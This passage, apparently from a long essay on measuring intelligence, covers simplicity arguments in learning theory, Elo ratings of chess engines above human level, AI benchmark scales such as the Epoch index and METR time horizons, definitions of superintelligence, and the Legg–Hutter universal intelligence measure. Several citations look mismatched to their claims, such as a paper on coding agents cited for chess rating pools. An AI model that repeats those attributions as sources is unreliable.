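The main objection to Bennett's proof is that it assumes all tasks are equally likely, an assumption Bennett states openly. If they are, the known cases carry no information about the others, so ruling something out can only make a hypothesis worse. Before there are any data, the best hypothesis in Bennett's system rules nothing out. But the real world has regularities, and a learner that expects the right ones can do better than one that keeps every possibility open. The arithmetic results are some evidence that weakness also helps on tasks with regularities.

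*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues for short hypotheses without Bennett's assumption. A hypothesis that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases has a 0.9ᵐ chance of fitting *m* random examples. If a learner considers 2²⁰ hypotheses, each 20 bits long, 176 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure that no hypothesis this bad fits them all. With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses, each 40 bits long, the learner needs 307 examples. Short hypotheses are safer because there are fewer of them, so fewer can fit the data by luck. The correct rule must still be among the hypotheses the learner considers.

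This argument supports small sets of hypotheses more than short hypotheses. Any 2²⁰ hypotheses, however complicated, can have 20-bit labels, which fits Bennett's point about language. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also gives a qualified defence of simplicity. It treats simplicity as a property of the whole set of hypotheses, and the learner's prior knowledge limits how small that set should be. A 2026 sequel of the same title extends the argument to much richer sets, where the learner has to balance simplicity against fit, and considers whether the argument really depends on simplicity.

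Part of the disagreement is about words. *Prime Successor Irreducibility* (2026) treats a hypothesis that commits to less as simpler, which makes weakness a form of Occam's razor, whereas Bennett insists on keeping the two separate. The razor's past successes do not settle the matter because, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes, it is hard to justify the razor without circular reasoning.

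Complexity is never sufficient for intelligence, and it is necessary only in Legg's restricted sense. In brains, behaviour and environments, it is at most a correlate of intelligence. Hochberg suggests that the two may be correlated partly because minds evolve to cope with complexity and then create more of it, which requires greater intelligence. Complexity is most useful for grading problems, but a subject's score still depends on which problems it solves and how much each one counts.

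## Chess engines: a scale that already runs past humans

Chess ratings are based on games between players, so the opponents' strength sets the difficulty and nobody has to choose a set of problems or decide how much each one counts. The physicist Arpad Elo introduced the standard rating system in the late 1950s. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, based on the odds that one player beats another. The best chess programs, known as engines, are now far stronger than any person, so chess shows what happens to a scale beyond the human level.

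### From ratings to expected scores

A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives the formula for the average score a player can expect per game:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's. For a player 400 points ahead, it is −400, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. The formula does not separate wins from draws. Over 11 games, a 400-point lead could mean ten wins and one loss, or nine wins and two draws.

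Each 400-point difference in rating multiplies the odds by ten. If A is a 10-to-1 favourite against B, and B is a 10-to-1 favourite against C, the formula makes A a 100-to-1 favourite against C, even if A and C never meet. The scale therefore needs a chain of opponents but no human reference point. Two engines that beat every human can still play each other, and the results show how far apart they are in strength.

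The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. Elo is therefore an interval scale with an arbitrary zero. A gap of 100 points implies the same odds between two beginners as between two grandmasters. Most animal tests do not provide an interval scale.

### How far above humans are the engines?

Magnus Carlsen is the highest-rated human player in December 2026, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind.

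Engines have their own rating lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reports two for chess variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. In Fischer random chess, the engine Reckless leads with a rating of 4101, just ahead of Stockfish 18 with 4093. In Chess324, Stockfish 18 leads with 3829.

Subtracting Carlsen's rating from these numbers does not validly predict how he would score against Stockfish, because the engines earned their ratings against other engines. The calculation would give him about one point in 1,670 games using the Fischer random figure and about one in 366 using the Chess324 figure. The developers of Stockfish explain that game results fix only the differences within a pool of players, and someone has to choose a reference rating to anchor the rest. Ratings from pools with different anchors are not comparable. *Do programming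 languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) avoids this problem for a collection of engines by having them all play the same panel of opponents at the same speed.

The same solution would be impractical for Carlsen and Stockfish. To measure the gap, a person would have to play until they had at least a handful of wins and draws, which could take thousands of games. Stockfish's developers say it is almost impossible to rate their engine on the human scale.

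Giving the engine a handicap could keep its games against people close enough to measure the difference in strength. In 2020 Stockfish's developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be about equal to the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Engines undoubtedly rank above people, but how far above is uncertain.

### Are engine ratings levelling off?

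Stockfish has improved steadily in its developers' own tests. Version 15 was 36 points stronger than version 14. Version 17 gained up to 46 points over version 16, version 18 gained up to 46 over version 17, and version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 over version 18.

The top rating on the Fischer random list seems to have changed much less. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) lists it as 4090 in December 2025, and *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) lists it as 4103 in February 2026. By September it was 4101. These differences are about as large as the margins of error, although Stockfish 19 was not yet on the list.

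This is partly because strong engines rarely beat each other. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) reports draw rates of up to 65 to 75 per cent among elite human players and 95 per cent among top engines. If 95 per cent of games are draws and the stronger engine wins the rest, it scores 0.525 per game, a lead of only 17 rating points. With 99 per cent draws, the largest possible lead would be 3.5 points.

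Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5 out of 100. Running the Elo formula backwards turns a score *s* into a rating lead:

lead = −400 × log₁₀(1/*s* − 1)

This gives a lead of about 60 points. If the draws did not count, 19 wins out of 21 would give a lead of about 390. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the engine's score across all games, while the second measures how often it wins the games that aren't drawn.

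To make differences between engines visible, developers often start test games from positions in which one side already has a clear advantage. Each engine plays both sides, so the stronger one can win from the better side and draw from the worse one. The measured gain therefore depends on the openings chosen. Engines are still improving, but the improvement shows less and less in results from the normal starting position.

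Correspondence chess, in which players may take days over a move and can usually consult engines, has the same problem. About 95 per cent of games between its top players are draws, and their ratings had stagnated. In 2023 the game's international federation replaced its Elo-based system with one designed by Glickman, in which the probability of a draw depends on the players' strength. Under Elo, two equal players have an expected score of 0.5 whether they are beginners or champions, but in Glickman's model frequent draws between them are also evidence that both are strong.

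Draws depend on players' motivation as well as their strength, so motivation is a contextual variable in chess too. Human players often agree to a draw because they value safety above winning, and they draw less when a win is worth much more, as in the 2026 Candidates Tournament.

### The ceiling: perfect play

A game such as chess has a best way to play, which more intelligence cannot improve on. A perfect player would follow every possible line of play to the end and choose the move that guarantees the best result against any defence. A child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. In 2007, after years of computation, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play in checkers from the starting position leads to a draw. Chess has far too many lines of play for any existing computer to search them all. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought the universe might contain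 enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that chess is a draw with perfect play, so a strong enough player can always avoid losing, and estimates that this happens at a rating of around 4000. Under the Elo formula, if a player rated 2800 drew one game in 50 against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player's rating would be about 3600. For that rating to be 4000, the 2800 player would have to draw only one game in 500. Nobody knows the true draw rate. Some engines are rated above 4000 on the Fischer random list, but that list has a different anchor, so their ratings do not refute Friedel's estimate.

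Perfect play may not have a single true rating. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players can have different ratings. Suppose a beginner always moves second, chooses the first reply at random and then plays perfectly. If the opponent opens in a corner, seven of the beginner's eight replies lose against best play. If the opponent opens in the centre, only four do. Both openings are perfect in the sense that neither risks a loss, but the corner player scores 0.94 on average and the centre player 0.75. These scores put the corner player 470 Elo points above the beginner and the centre player 191 above, yet the two would draw every game against each other.

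This example also breaks the chain of odds, because the ratings against the beginner wrongly predict that the corner player will usually beat the centre player. A rating summarises results against particular opponents, and can be treated as a property of the player only when those results are consistent with one another.

### The same progress in different units

Most of the difficulties so far concern measuring a player's position on the scale. A separate question is what distances on the scale mean, and chess is useful here because its alternative units are easy to compare. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength in the Bradley–Terry model, and that this strength is the more basic quantity. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other.

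Imagine four programs, each 400 points stronger than the one before, and compare them with a fixed opponent that is equal to the first:

| Program | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score | 1 / (1 − score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 11 |
| C | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 101 |
| D | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 | 1,001 |

If these programs came out at regular intervals, the same games would show linear progress in Elo, exponential progress in odds and almost no progress in expected score. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast chess, where AI supposedly improves only linearly, with faster progress in other fields. That contrast may come only from the habit of measuring chess in Elo.

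The last column uses a rescaling from Hutter, who imagines a chess program whose intelligence, *I*, rises steadily until it reaches 1, the value for perfect play. On the scale 1/(1 − *I*), the same program scores 10 at *I* = 0.9 and 100 at *I* = 0.99, and its score goes to infinity as *I* approaches 1. The rescaling turns a bounded score into an unbounded one without changing how the program plays. It is not an unusual choice, since applying it to the expected score gives the odds plus one.

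Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains a thousandth of a point on it seems only slightly more intelligent. But he acknowledges that a tiny advantage might decide which nearly perfect agents survive, as split seconds decide a race. So the more natural unit may depend on whether we care about the quality of play or its consequences.

Some conclusions do not depend on the unit. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either one grows without bound, the other does too. Elo and odds are similar because Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds, and a logarithm grows without bound whenever its input does. People using them would agree on whether progress reaches infinity by a certain date, even if they disagreed on whether it was linear or exponential until then. Expected score is not similar to either, since it can never exceed 1.

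Ord gives reliability as another example. As a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes on a set of tasks, the average time between its failures can go to infinity while its share of correct answers reaches 100 per cent. An infinite time between failures would mean only that the system had mastered those tasks. Ord makes a similar point about time horizons, a common measure of current AI models.

The choice of unit also affects Yudkowsky's line, on which the human range is tiny compared with the space beyond it. If a weak human player is rated 1000, Carlsen 2804 and, for illustration, an engine 3829, then the human range covers 1,804 Elo points and the step from Carlsen to the engine only 1,025. In Bradley–Terry strength, if the weak player has a value of 1, Carlsen has about 32,000 and the engine about 12 million, so the step from Carlsen to the engine is more than 360 times as long as the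 human range. Game results can't show which scale gives the right picture, because both predict the same results.

### What chess leaves out

Chess has such a precise scale because every player has the same goal, the rules never change and both sides can tell who won. Elsewhere, people first have to decide which goals count and how to weight them, as with the profiles of animal abilities. Great skill at one goal may also not help with any other. Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could only play chess.

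An Elo rating also applies only to those who can play chess. A raven has no rating, and it would be a mistake to rate it zero, because zero on this scale is a level of play.

Chess engines also have the full rules and the complete position, so they can improve simply by calculating more or better. In most real problems, some of the necessary information is missing. Ord notes that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments to gain knowledge, might be unable to predict chaotic systems and could still lose a game that was unbalanced from the start. A mind that reached one of these limits might still be improvable in other respects, whereas a perfect chess player could improve only its results against players who make mistakes.

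## Current AI models: scores that run past the human range

Developers can rate a chess engine by having it play other engines, but they judge most AI models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The usual score is the percentage of tasks solved, which stops measuring progress once a model solves nearly all of them. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of the model, reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where no later model can score higher.

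Benchmarks also can't distinguish between models that are too weak to solve any of their problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group Epoch AI, combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Their data cover 179 models but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that have taken both easy and hard benchmarks connect the others, as shared opponents connect chess players who never meet. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

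score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which is steep if its tasks are all about equally hard. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The Elo formula has the same form, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the actual scores.

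The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixed the zero and unit of the published version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. The index has no maximum. It also has no true zero, so Fable 5.2's score being 34 per cent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's does not mean that it is 34 per cent more capable.

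On Ho and colleagues' original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, so one index point is about 0.042 units. The table uses this conversion and the formula to show what a point means on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 5.

| Benchmark's difficulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) | GPT-5 (150) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 98.5% | 99.99% |
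| 150 | 1.5% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 174 | 0.01% | 0.6% | 50% |

Each benchmark distinguishes only between models whose ability is close to its difficulty. On the easiest benchmark, the score rises by 48.5 percentage points over the 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but by only 1.5 percentage points over the next 24 index points.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it. The forum post *General capability* objects that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. The objection is sound because, as with Elo and odds, we could stretch the scale, adjust the curve to match, and predict the same scores. The index is therefore an interval scale only if we accept its S-shaped curve.

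The scores also change as new data arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, three points lower than in November. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Epoch AI reports a score of 162, with a range of 159 to 166. A lead of a few points can therefore be due to chance. Since changing its method in November, Epoch can also express such leads as probabilities. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

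A scale without a maximum still needs tasks that some models fail. In 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models, though they suspected this overstated the difficulty. Within a year, Astra had come close to the maximum score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Under the S-shaped curve, a score of exactly 100 per cent would require infinite capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which places 733 model versions on a similar scale, avoids infinities by treating every score above 99.5 per cent as 99.5. If two models solved every task on every benchmark, neither method could rank one above the other. Chess engines can be compared by playing each other, but comparing these models requires people, or perhaps other models, to keep writing harder tests.

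### One factor, uneven profiles

Placing models on a single line also means assuming that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true, but the assumption works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, capability and difficulty together explained 81 per cent of the variation between models on average. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the capability estimates were partly based on the same scores.

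Factor analysis gives similar results. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reported a general factor that accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in performance, using data that included 1,232 models from a public leaderboard. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results better than one.

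A share of 85 per cent is far above the roughly half that *g* accounts for in people, but the two populations are very different. Some language models are many times larger than others and have learned from far more text, which tends to raise all their scores. Testing toddlers and adults together would produce a very strong factor for the same reason, since age improves performance on almost everything. The factor in language models may therefore reflect the resources that went into each model more than how its abilities are related.

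The leading models differ in their strengths. Lee reports separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it scored lower in software engineering, 164 to 167. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's models showed the reverse. They regard this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different abilities.

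These gaps of a few points are small compared with the 48-point gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. The models' profiles are much more uneven by human standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index. A general factor would not reveal a weakness that all the models share, just as it would not reveal that every rat fails a task.

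### Time horizons

The time horizon compares AI models with people, while the index compares them only with one another. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success.

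Suppose a model solves half of all two-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then solves a third of four-hour tasks and 80 per cent of half-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent horizon is two hours and its 80 per cent horizon is half an hour.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works, and models usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't show how much a model's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

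Hours have a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one, but this does not mean the model is twice as intelligent. When the Epoch index started, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon. The same progress therefore looks steady in points and exponential in hours, just as a steady rise in a chess player's Elo rating corresponds to exponential growth in their odds of winning.

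The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Long tasks are a particular problem because there are few of them and the human completion times are often guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

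In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

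Extending the horizon to other kinds of work is therefore risky. At 5 points per doubling, Fable 5.2's lead of 24 points over GPT-5 would imply a horizon of about 64 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on real work inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

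Ord's point about the time between failures also applies to horizons, which have no upper limit. In the example above, suppose that the model's horizon grows from two hours to 2,000 and its odds still halve with each doubling of length. Its odds on a two-hour task are then 1,000 to 1, a success rate of 99.9 per cent. As the horizon goes to infinity, the success rate on tasks of any given length goes to 100 per cent. An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, not infinite intelligence. (This assumes that the curve keeps its slope. A model that solved 60 per cent of tasks at every length would also have an infinite 50 per cent horizon, without being reliable at all.)

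Ord adds that a model with an infinite horizon might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power.

### Learning efficiency and tests made for animals

Chollet regards learning from few examples as the core of intelligence. Ord summarises this view as treating intelligence as capability per unit of input, rather than capability alone, where input can include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. If one program masters a game after 10 rounds and another reaches the same level after 10,000, a benchmark of playing strength gives them equal scores, but Chollet would consider the first far more intelligent.

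This definition addresses a weakness of benchmarks, since a company can often raise a score by training on similar tasks. But it is hard to decide which inputs count, as it was with the flatworm's regrown head. A language model may learn a new puzzle from three examples, but only after training on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. A child has read almost nothing, but inherits a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

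Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to limit the influence of earlier learning by using unfamiliar problems. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the third version, ARC-AGI-3, measures how efficiently an agent learns new interactive environments, and that Claude Opus 5 easily led the test in mid-2026. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent.

The software company MindStudio notes that Astra took the test with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison had none. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from the adapter, a contextual variable like the number of pecks Wright required of his pigeons. The ARC Prize team, which runs the test, called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence. Astra can clearly learn new environments of this kind well, but the result is weaker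 evidence about its efficiency in Chollet's full sense, which would also count what went into training.

Comparative psychologists have also long used unfamiliar problems, and some researchers have adapted their experiments to test AI. In the Animal-AI Environment, a program controls a simple body in a simulated arena and has to find food. It may have to go around a transparent barrier, as the striped mice did, or remember food that has rolled out of sight.

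Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI agents on the same tasks. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were significantly better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects. Both did poorly at using tools. In 2024 Mecattaf and colleagues tested language models that could also process images. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but children still did better.

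Both results are too old to show what current models can do, but they show that a child and a program can take the same test of an animal's skills, which few other benchmarks allow. The comparison has the usual weaknesses, because a child may have played many video games and a program may interpret the images poorly. A raven would need a physical version of the arena, so its test would not be quite the same.

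### Scales anchored in people

Another way to make scores meaningful is to tie them to how many people could do the same thing. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a task demands of abilities such as reasoning or knowledge. The scale for each ability relates its levels to the share of people who could meet the demand. Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 63 kinds of task and drew up ability profiles for 15 language models.

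For example, with steps of ten, a task is at level 1 if one person in ten can do it and at level 3 if one in a thousand can. A model that usually succeeds at level 3 tasks can do what only one person in a thousand can. Difficulty measured this way does not depend on which AI models exist, and each step up always means that a tenth as many people can do the task.

About 8 billion people are alive, so a task that exactly one of them can do is at level 9.9. If nobody can do a task, the share is zero and the formula gives an infinite level. Human results therefore cannot show how much two such tasks differ in difficulty, even if the difference is enormous. Written rubrics could describe higher levels of demand, but nobody could check the spacing of those levels by counting the people who reach them.

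People can also fail a task for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. No human can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in a second, but a laptop can. A scale that ranks tasks only by how many people can solve them would put this task above proving a hard theorem that three people understand.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) rates AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" system the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. At the fifth and highest level, a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are also rated as narrow or general, so the chess engine Stockfish is superhuman but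 narrow.

The percentiles give the lower levels a clear meaning, but like benchmark scores, they end at 100. Every version of Stockfish that can beat the world champion is in the same category, even though later versions are stronger.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) sets a similar limit on each of its ten dimensions. A system scores 0 at a chosen baseline and 1 at a reference level, such as the performance of an expert team, and cannot score above 1. If the baseline is 10 completed jobs a day and an expert team completes 40, a system that completes 400 gets the same score as the team.

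Time horizons have this problem too. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded, so a task that nobody can finish has no measured length. Experts can estimate one, but they would be guessing how long a hypothetical person who could finish the task would take.

### Superintelligence as a very large team

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind, compares AI with groups of people as well as individuals. It defines an AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks of human interest. Systems such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, do not qualify as ASI.

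The report suggests that an ASI should, at minimum, reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single task for ten years with the technology and knowledge of 2010. It should also be at least ten times faster. If the team had 30,000 experts, it would put in 300,000 person-years of work, and the system would have to do better within a year.

The date keeps the human standard fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. If the team could use any tools, it could build an ASI and have it do the task, so no system could ever pass. With 2010 technology, the team has computers and the internet, but none of the AI developed since.

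Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of humans. This definition would not require comparing the system with a rival human team, but they thought it would set a higher bar, perhaps much higher, because people working with a powerful AI could still add something for a long time. They worried that readers would take it to mean that humans were obsolete.

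Comparing AI with a team sets the reference point far above any individual, but nobody can run the experiment. Ten years of work by 30,000 experts would be extremely expensive even for one task, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. A larger team also isn't always better. Thousands of grandmasters might play chess no better than the strongest of them, so the report allows the team to rely on its best member or on a group of the best size. Most importantly, the proposal provides a threshold rather than a unit of measurement. Two systems that both pass may differ greatly, and the comparison with the team would not show by how much.

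### Problems that no human had solved

Mathematics problems that no one has managed to solve can test AI models beyond the human record. A solution is still either right or wrong, and proof-checking programs such as Lean can verify every step, so people can check solutions they could not have found themselves.

In 2026 AI systems solved several such problems. Genewein and colleagues mention OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000 for settling the Navier–Stokes problem. Genewein and colleagues also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up certain calculations. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking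 the scarce work* that in November 2026 physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between elementary particles. The written version is 1,147 pages long.

These proofs are the clearest evidence that AI can do intellectual work beyond anything people had managed. The evidence is stronger because the problems are famous. An obscure problem may be open only because few people have tried it, but many excellent mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes. The results do not show that people could never have found the proofs, or that the systems would pass Genewein and colleagues' test. That test covers far more than mathematics, and no coordinated team of tens of thousands has ever spent ten years on one of these problems.

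The scores also don't place AI above people under the partial order, because models failed on Epoch's office work and METR's tests of judgement. Such tasks are harder to use above the human level, because people usually have to mark them. If human experts provide the reference answers for a test of philosophical arguments, a model that judged the arguments better than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

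Open problems do not provide a unit of measurement either. Nobody knows whether the step from Navier–Stokes to Yang–Mills is larger than the step from school algebra to Navier–Stokes, because there is only one solution to compare and no population of solvers. Researchers can also use each problem only once, because after a proof appears, the next model may have read it during training. Success would then reflect memory as much as reasoning.

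## The universal intelligence measure, and whether formal scales have a maximum

Benchmarks can't distinguish between models that solve every task in them, and someone has to choose the tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid both problems by including every task that a computer program can set. Their universal intelligence measure sums an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. An agent can be anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person.

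### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent, π, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment, μ. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity.

In each round, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every round, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good learner will notice and change its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because dogs and most programs can't understand a task explained in words.

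Total reward depends on how long the game lasts. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per round from the start, while another averages 0.2 during 80 rounds of exploration and then earns 1 per round. After 100 rounds, the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a deadline by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. How much later rewards count then depends on the environment.

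The term 2^(−*K*) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. This is a version of Occam's razor. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. The measure includes both continuations as environments but gives the simpler one more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns does better on average.

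### Easy problems count most

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits:

| | Simple environment | Complex environment | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/1,024 | |
| Agent A's reward | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.9 | 1 | 0.113 |

A ranks higher than B, even though B does almost as well in the simple environment and perfectly in the complex one, where A fails completely. Many people would call B more intelligent.

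One defence of this order is that the example leaves out most of the complex environments. If there were 13 environments of 10 bits, and B succeeded in all of them while A failed, B would overtake A. But the weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so the combined weight of the environments above some level of complexity must be tiny. An agent that improved only in those would hardly raise its score.

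A would earn more than B on average if environments were drawn at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, so ranking A above B is right if the score is meant to predict that average, but wrong if it is meant to measure who can solve hard problems. Complexity is also only a rough guide to difficulty.

Nobody can calculate exact scores, because no program can compute *K* for every environment, but Legg and Hutter could rank some simple agents. An agent that records which action brings the most reward after each observation ranks above one that acts at random and above Deep Blue, which cannot exploit even trivial patterns outside chess. Remembering two rounds instead of one or planning ahead raises an agent's rank further.

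They illustrate planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward, and climbing earns nothing but leads to a larger reward for sliding down. Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will usually stay at the bottom.

Unlike an IQ or a rat's factor score, an agent's universal intelligence does not depend on how others perform. But an agent that acts at random still earns some reward, so it scores above zero. Zero therefore does not mark the absence of intelligence, and the measure is not a ratio scale of intelligence.

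### AIXI, the agent at the top

AIXI, an agent Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible score. It initially treats every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones a higher probability, and updates these probabilities after each observation. It then works out how much reward each course of action would bring in each environment, averages the results weighted by probability, and takes the best action.

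In the example with two environments, AIXI would start with odds of 128 to 1 in favour of the simple one. If it then made observations that were certain in the complex environment but had a 1-in-1,000 chance in the simple one, the odds would become about 8 to 1 in favour of the complex one.

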